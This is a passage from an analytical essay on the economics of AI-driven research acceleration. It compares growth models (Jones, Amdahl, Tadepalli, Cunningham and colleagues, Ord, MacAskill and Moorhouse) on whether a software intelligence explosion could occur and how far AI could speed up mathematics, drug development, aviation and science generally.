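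In Jones's model, becoming ten times as good at one of four equally expensive tasks would speed up progress only 1.45 times when θ is −1. The results differ so much because the models rest on different assumptions about what better thinking does. Agrawal and his co-authors assume that it directly replaces laboratory work, since choosing better molecules means wasting fewer tests, while Jones assumes that most of the laboratory work still has to be done.

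Even when the stages multiply, the gains are limited because the chance of success at each stage can't rise above 100%. In the example, perfect questions would double the number of discoveries, perfect ideas would multiply it by five and perfect choices of molecule by 100. Together, they would multiply it by 1,000, and after that the team could speed up only by running more tests. How much AI can add therefore depends on how much of today's search is wasted, as in the example of the 1,024 hypotheses.

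Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect human judgement to remain indispensable for at least some stages of research over roughly the next ten years, especially where data are scarce. One of their examples is a project by Meta and Georgia Tech to find materials that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The team used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model to screen possible materials. Critics said the materials it picked out wouldn't bind carbon dioxide well enough, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A member of the team replied that they had been trying out methods and hadn't claimed to have conclusively identified new materials.

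The example shows that a fast search with a poor standard of success can waste a lot of effort, but not that only people can set the standard. The three economists also wrote in March that mathematicians would still have to be the main architects of proofs, but by October OpenAI's model was solving open problems, mostly from a single prompt. Their view still looks right for choosing questions, where AI has shown much less skill.

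### Mathematics, drugs and aircraft

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, gives rough estimates for several fields. He thinks intelligence and routine mathematical work might account for 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, but that AI could address only about 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace expensive fleets. He gives no percentage for drug development, so the table assumes that 60% of the effort goes on trials and laboratory work that AI can't improve:

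| Field | Share AI can't improve | Limit from Amdahl's law | Limit from Jones's model (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| Drug development | 60% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Commercial aviation | 70% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |

Jones's model gives higher limits than Amdahl's law because it lets a field move people and money from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. That may not work in mathematics. If the remaining task is for one person to understand a very long proof, adding ten colleagues won't make it ten times as fast, so Amdahl's law gives a better estimate.

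For a field like mathematics, the result also depends heavily on the share of tasks that AI can't improve, which nobody knows. If that share is 5% instead of 10%, the limit on the speedup in Jones's model rises from 100 times to 400 times, and at 1% it is 10,000 times. The model supports the claim that superintelligence could speed up mathematics enormously, but we can't use it to determine whether the speedup would be a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold without knowing that share.

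The share of tasks AI can do also depends on what counts as progress. If the aim is to produce correct proofs, AI can already do most of the work, and a computer can check the result. But for people to understand mathematics better, they still have to read and absorb the proofs, as they are now trying to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Posing good problems may also remain a human task for some time.

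AlphaFold solved almost all of one narrow problem in biology, finding a protein's shape, but that is only one of many tasks in developing a cancer drug. Jones says biologists consider it a huge achievement but don't expect it to make cancer drug discovery ten times as fast. Even a tenfold increase in cancer drugs would be only part of helping people live longer, because patients who survived cancer would still be at risk of heart disease and dementia.

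The limit of 2.8 for drug development applies to progress per dollar. The gain would come partly from running more trials with the money saved elsewhere and partly from getting more out of each trial, but the trials wouldn't be any shorter.

The search model of Agrawal and his co-authors allows a larger gain. About one in ten drugs now gets through trials, so an AI that always chose the right drug would get about ten times as many successes from the same number of trials. But it would need to predict a drug's effects in the human body almost perfectly, and the data for that come mainly from trials.

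Duraisamy warns that his percentages could change once AI crosses some threshold, for instance if it found new ways around physical bottlenecks. He considers this possible for fusion energy but rules out a tenfold speed-up in aviation.

Software is at the other extreme. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that nearly every stage of software development, including testing, takes place on a computer. An AI can go from question to test and back thousands of times without waiting for anything physical. Jones likewise expects AI to have its biggest effects where all the work is already done on a computer, such as in developing machine-learning algorithms, which improves AI itself.

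## Whether AI can improve itself faster than ideas get harder to find

AI research differs from other sciences because the AI it produces can do the next round of research, whereas a better drug doesn't make pharmacologists more productive. A more efficient AI lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If those researchers make AI more efficient again, progress could speed up. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, in which case progress could gradually slow down.

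A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with no growth in computing hardware or human researchers. In the simplest model, whether one happens depends on whether AI improves itself faster than ideas get harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

The model starts from the simplest formula for progress, Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1 − β), which goes back to Charles Jones in 1995. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this kind of model in 2025 to AI that does all of its own research, and Davidson and three co-authors developed it further in 2026. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the derivation.

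Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing power. If a company runs its AI researchers on a fixed amount of computing, C, their total effort is R = C × A. Putting this into the formula gives

Ȧ = (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as AI becomes more efficient if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

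Suppose λ is 0.6, so that twice as many AI researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress, and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The outcome then depends on β:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 9 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6 months | 42 months |
| All ten doublings | 7.5 years | 20 years |

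At a steady pace, ten doublings would take ten years. With a β of 0.5, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and with a β of 0.8, each takes 15% more.

### Estimates for AI research

Bloom and his co-authors found a β of 0.2 for computer chips, which would pass this test, but 3.1 for the American economy, which would not, so AI research needs its own estimate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use figures that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated from the history of three areas of AI research. The ratios of λ to β were between 1.2 and 1.9, and any ratio above 1 means acceleration. But in two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends well below 1.

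On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. At those values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, AI progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months.

That may be too quick. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, which is hard to believe when researchers partly repeat one another's work. If λ is 0.75 and its ratio to β, which determines whether progress accelerates, is the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 30 months. It takes longer because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which is smaller in this case.

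The estimated ratio could also be wrong. AI companies' computing power grew rapidly during the years these estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If so, the ratio would be lower on fixed hardware. But most estimates also ignore improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and counting these could raise the ratio.

The calculation also applies only once AI does all the research. Anthropic says that in March 2026 AI did 1% of its research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and that by August this share had reached 26%. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level in all of this work, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, as long as expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models.

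### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before AI can do everything. In the model, AI can improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can do, or in efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

Neither plentiful AI labour nor the ability to automate nearly every task is enough by itself. Like Benjamin Jones, Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises total research effort to only about 6 times what people achieve alone, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do nearly every task, but a company's chips can run only as many AI researchers as it has human ones, research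 effort can at most double. Making AI more capable would then only spread the same computing over more tasks.

Tadepalli compares growth in efficiency with growth in research staff. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of research effort has therefore produced roughly 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion.

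Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths vary in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45, meaning that each doubling of research effort produces 3.45 doublings, or an 11-fold rise, in the most that research could achieve with unlimited AI labour.

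The inputs are all uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of them, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

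The capability estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the time a task takes a person determines whether AI can do it. A scientist may choose a research question in an afternoon, yet AI has shown little skill at this. If AI learns to do month-long programming projects but still can't do a few short tasks, the people who do those tasks will limit the pace of research for longer than the time horizon suggests.

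### How much each new model helps

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues address the question more directly by asking how much a slightly better AI has to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score.

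They estimate that AI training efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. To keep up this pace without more people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort by themselves, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

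The gain so far seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made programmers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a doubling would mean only about 4% per point.

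But the average gain per point doesn't show whether that gain has been rising. If the first eight points had each added 3% and the last eight had each added 15%, productivity would also have risen almost fourfold, and the newest models would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

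Such an acceleration might be brief. If the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the cost. Some methods are also close to their limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

### Whether many weak researchers can replace a strong one

Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of an AI, but it doesn't make the AI smarter. In the basic model, this difference doesn't matter. In Tadepalli's view, this has the implausible implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

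*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a chess game that supports this view. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move after four world-class players had suggested options. But voting is a crude way to combine people's thinking, and a research team could divide up the work and test its ideas.

If weak researchers can't replace strong ones, the basic condition is wrong in two ways. First, extra copies add less and less, so λ falls towards zero as they multiply, and an acceleration that began with λ above β would eventually stop. This happens in the apple-picking model when an agent runs out of ideas within its reach. Second, a more capable AI would contribute more than its efficiency suggests. Chan and colleagues note that gains in capability could expand the research workforce by more than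 their calculation assumes.

Tadepalli's model solves only part of this problem. In the model, no number of copies can do a task that is beyond the AI's ability, but on tasks the AI can do, one brilliant performance is still equivalent to many adequate ones. An AI with better research taste than any human would count only as more efficient at tasks that require taste. Ord similarly objects that the basic model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaves out intelligence.

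This matters less where a computer can pick out the best of many attempts. A computer can do this in much of AI research, because it can measure whether a new training method lowers the cost of reaching a given score, but it can't judge choices about what AI should learn next this way.

### Why growth can't reach infinity on a schedule

When λ exceeds β, the basic formula predicts infinite efficiency by a particular date. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 15 years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some limit would stop it first.

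Ord showed in August that even the mathematics makes infinity too easy to reach, because the formula treats progress as continuous, while AI improves in generations. An AI has to design and train its successor before the successor can start work. If each generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large they are. To reach infinity in a finite time, the time per generation would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit.

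Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take just under four years, and each later one takes a month. Speed then never becomes infinite, but after five years it is about 260,000 times its starting value.

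Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI generations could become arbitrarily short. Training a leading model can take three months or more. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but such improvements would probably run out soon if the model itself stayed the same. Ord therefore thinks growth could plausibly speed up for a while, settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

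This also makes an explosion hard to recognise from early data. If AI's abilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, they would be growing faster than exponentially, but they would never become infinite even if the pattern continued.

### Experimental compute

AI research needs *experimental compute*, the computing power that runs experiments, much as biology needs laboratories and samples. Experimental compute doesn't include the computing power that runs AI systems working as researchers. Human AI researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which cites interviews David Owen of Epoch AI held with them.

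Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two conflicting answers, both based on the same 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. That suggests they could easily use computing in place of people, and the baseline estimate of σ is 2.58.

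The second model counts experiments close in size to the leading AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than pay. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The resulting estimate is −0.10, effectively zero.

The condition for an explosion changes completely between the two:

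| Elasticity σ | Condition for acceleration | Result if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ greater than β | Speeds up |
| Exactly 1, with experiments and thinking equally important | Half of λ greater than β | Slows down |
| Below 1 | β below 0 | Slows down |

If β were below zero, growth would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A software intelligence explosion is therefore very unlikely if their second model is right.

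The data are too weak to decide between the models. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

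Better thinking could also get more research out of the same amount of computing. If experiments at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, a company could run a thousand times as many. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 already needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to get the same result. But a gain like this raises the limit only once, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to escape it.

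Many of the most striking results omit the compute needed for experiments. These include the basic condition and the calculation that AI progress could become ten times as fast in 17 months. Tadepalli also omits it, while calling it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues count it as an input to research, but their 15% threshold applies only at one moment. Each further point of capability would add less as experiments became scarcer relative to AI labour.

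AI companies could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen teams more AI labour, more experimental compute, or both, and comparing their progress. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and his co-authors suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### A century of science in a decade

Even without a software intelligence explosion, AI could greatly accelerate the rest of science. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

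They use the simplest formula for progress, with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which gives technological progress of 1.25% a year. Making progress ten times as fast requires 21.5 times as much research effort immediately, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort must then grow by 40% a year because ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total rise of about 600-fold.

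MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than that. They estimate that efficiency gains and new chips multiply the research AI could do by at least 25 each year. In their conservative scenario, the multiplier falls to five after AI matches the world's human researchers. Research effort would still grow ten-million-fold in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the current rate.

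With these numbers, β is far above λ, so technology as a whole couldn't sustain its own acceleration. The argument doesn't assume that it could, because the extra effort comes from continued growth in AI. The conservative scenario also includes no software intelligence explosion, but it does assume that companies keep adding chips and improving their algorithms.

The larger weakness, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, is that the formula counts only thinking. They still expect a century in a decade despite the need for equipment and experiments, for three main reasons:

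- Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could advance so far that they make up for slow progress elsewhere.
- AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best experiments and analysing the results. It could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and later run others with robots.
- Developers could train AI specifically for research. It could study a new area of mathematics for the equivalent of a million years and be expert in many fields at once.

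The first reason depends on what counts as a century of progress. If half of all fields become 20 times as fast and the other half don't speed up at all, the ordinary average speedup is 10.5, which is enough. But if progress needs advances in both halves, as a new drug needs both chemistry and clinical trials, the harmonic mean is a better measure, and it is only 1.9.

The second reason is stronger, but its force depends on how many of today's experiments are avoidable, which nobody has measured across science.

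In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case in which researchers run out of work they can do in parallel. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds a fixed amount to the rate of progress, instead of multiplying it by 5.6 as in the original formula. A ten-million-fold increase makes progress about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get any harder to find. But effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If it grows steadily until then, progress is about seven times as fast on average, so the decade brings roughly 70 years of progress. It would bring less if ideas got harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is no longer clear if parallel work is limited in this way.

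### Why gains in AI research may not carry over

A software intelligence explosion would have much less effect on the rest of science if it improved only the skills that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to keep accelerating.

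AI research could advance faster than other sciences because it gives unusually good feedback. Developers can train the next model on thousands of attempts that a computer has scored, which is much harder to do in biology. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work that nobody knows how to score.

Cunningham and his co-authors therefore think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. They suggest that AI might solve old puzzles in mathematics and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields advance slowly. The mathematical discoveries of October and November fit this pattern, but they don't show that AI research itself has started to accelerate.

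Narrow progress in AI could still help other fields. An AI optimizing only for higher test scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would be very valuable in biology, where data are expensive.

### What each result assumes about leads

β describes how quickly leads get harder to find, so most of these results depend on it. They also make other assumptions about leads:

| Result | What it assumes about leads | What follows if this is wrong |
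|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β | Leads get harder to find at a steady rate, and more AI labour always finds more of them | Progress slows when AI has used up the leads within its reach |
| Tadepalli's two conditions | The same, and AI will take over the work of finding leads as it masters longer tasks | People's supply of leads limits progress for longer |
| Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold | AI's leads get harder to find as fast as people's did | The threshold is higher if they get harder faster, and lower if they do so more slowly |
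| Whitfill and Wu's second model | Finding out which leads work takes large experiments | Better thinking can keep progress accelerating on the same chips |
| Ord's limit on growth | Nothing | The limit holds however many leads there are |
| A century of progress in a decade | Enough thinking can find and develop leads across science as a whole | Fields that wait for new evidence fall far behind |

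β may also change, because every estimate of it comes from people's discoveries. An AI that found leads beyond human reach could lower it, while an AI that only worked through leads people had left unused could make rapid progress and then face a much higher β. Suppose λ is 0.6, and β is 0.5 for the first ten doublings of efficiency and 0.8 for the next ten. The growth rate doubles over the first ten, which would look like the start of an explosion. Over the next ten it falls to a quarter of that peak, leaving progress half as fast as when AI took over the research.
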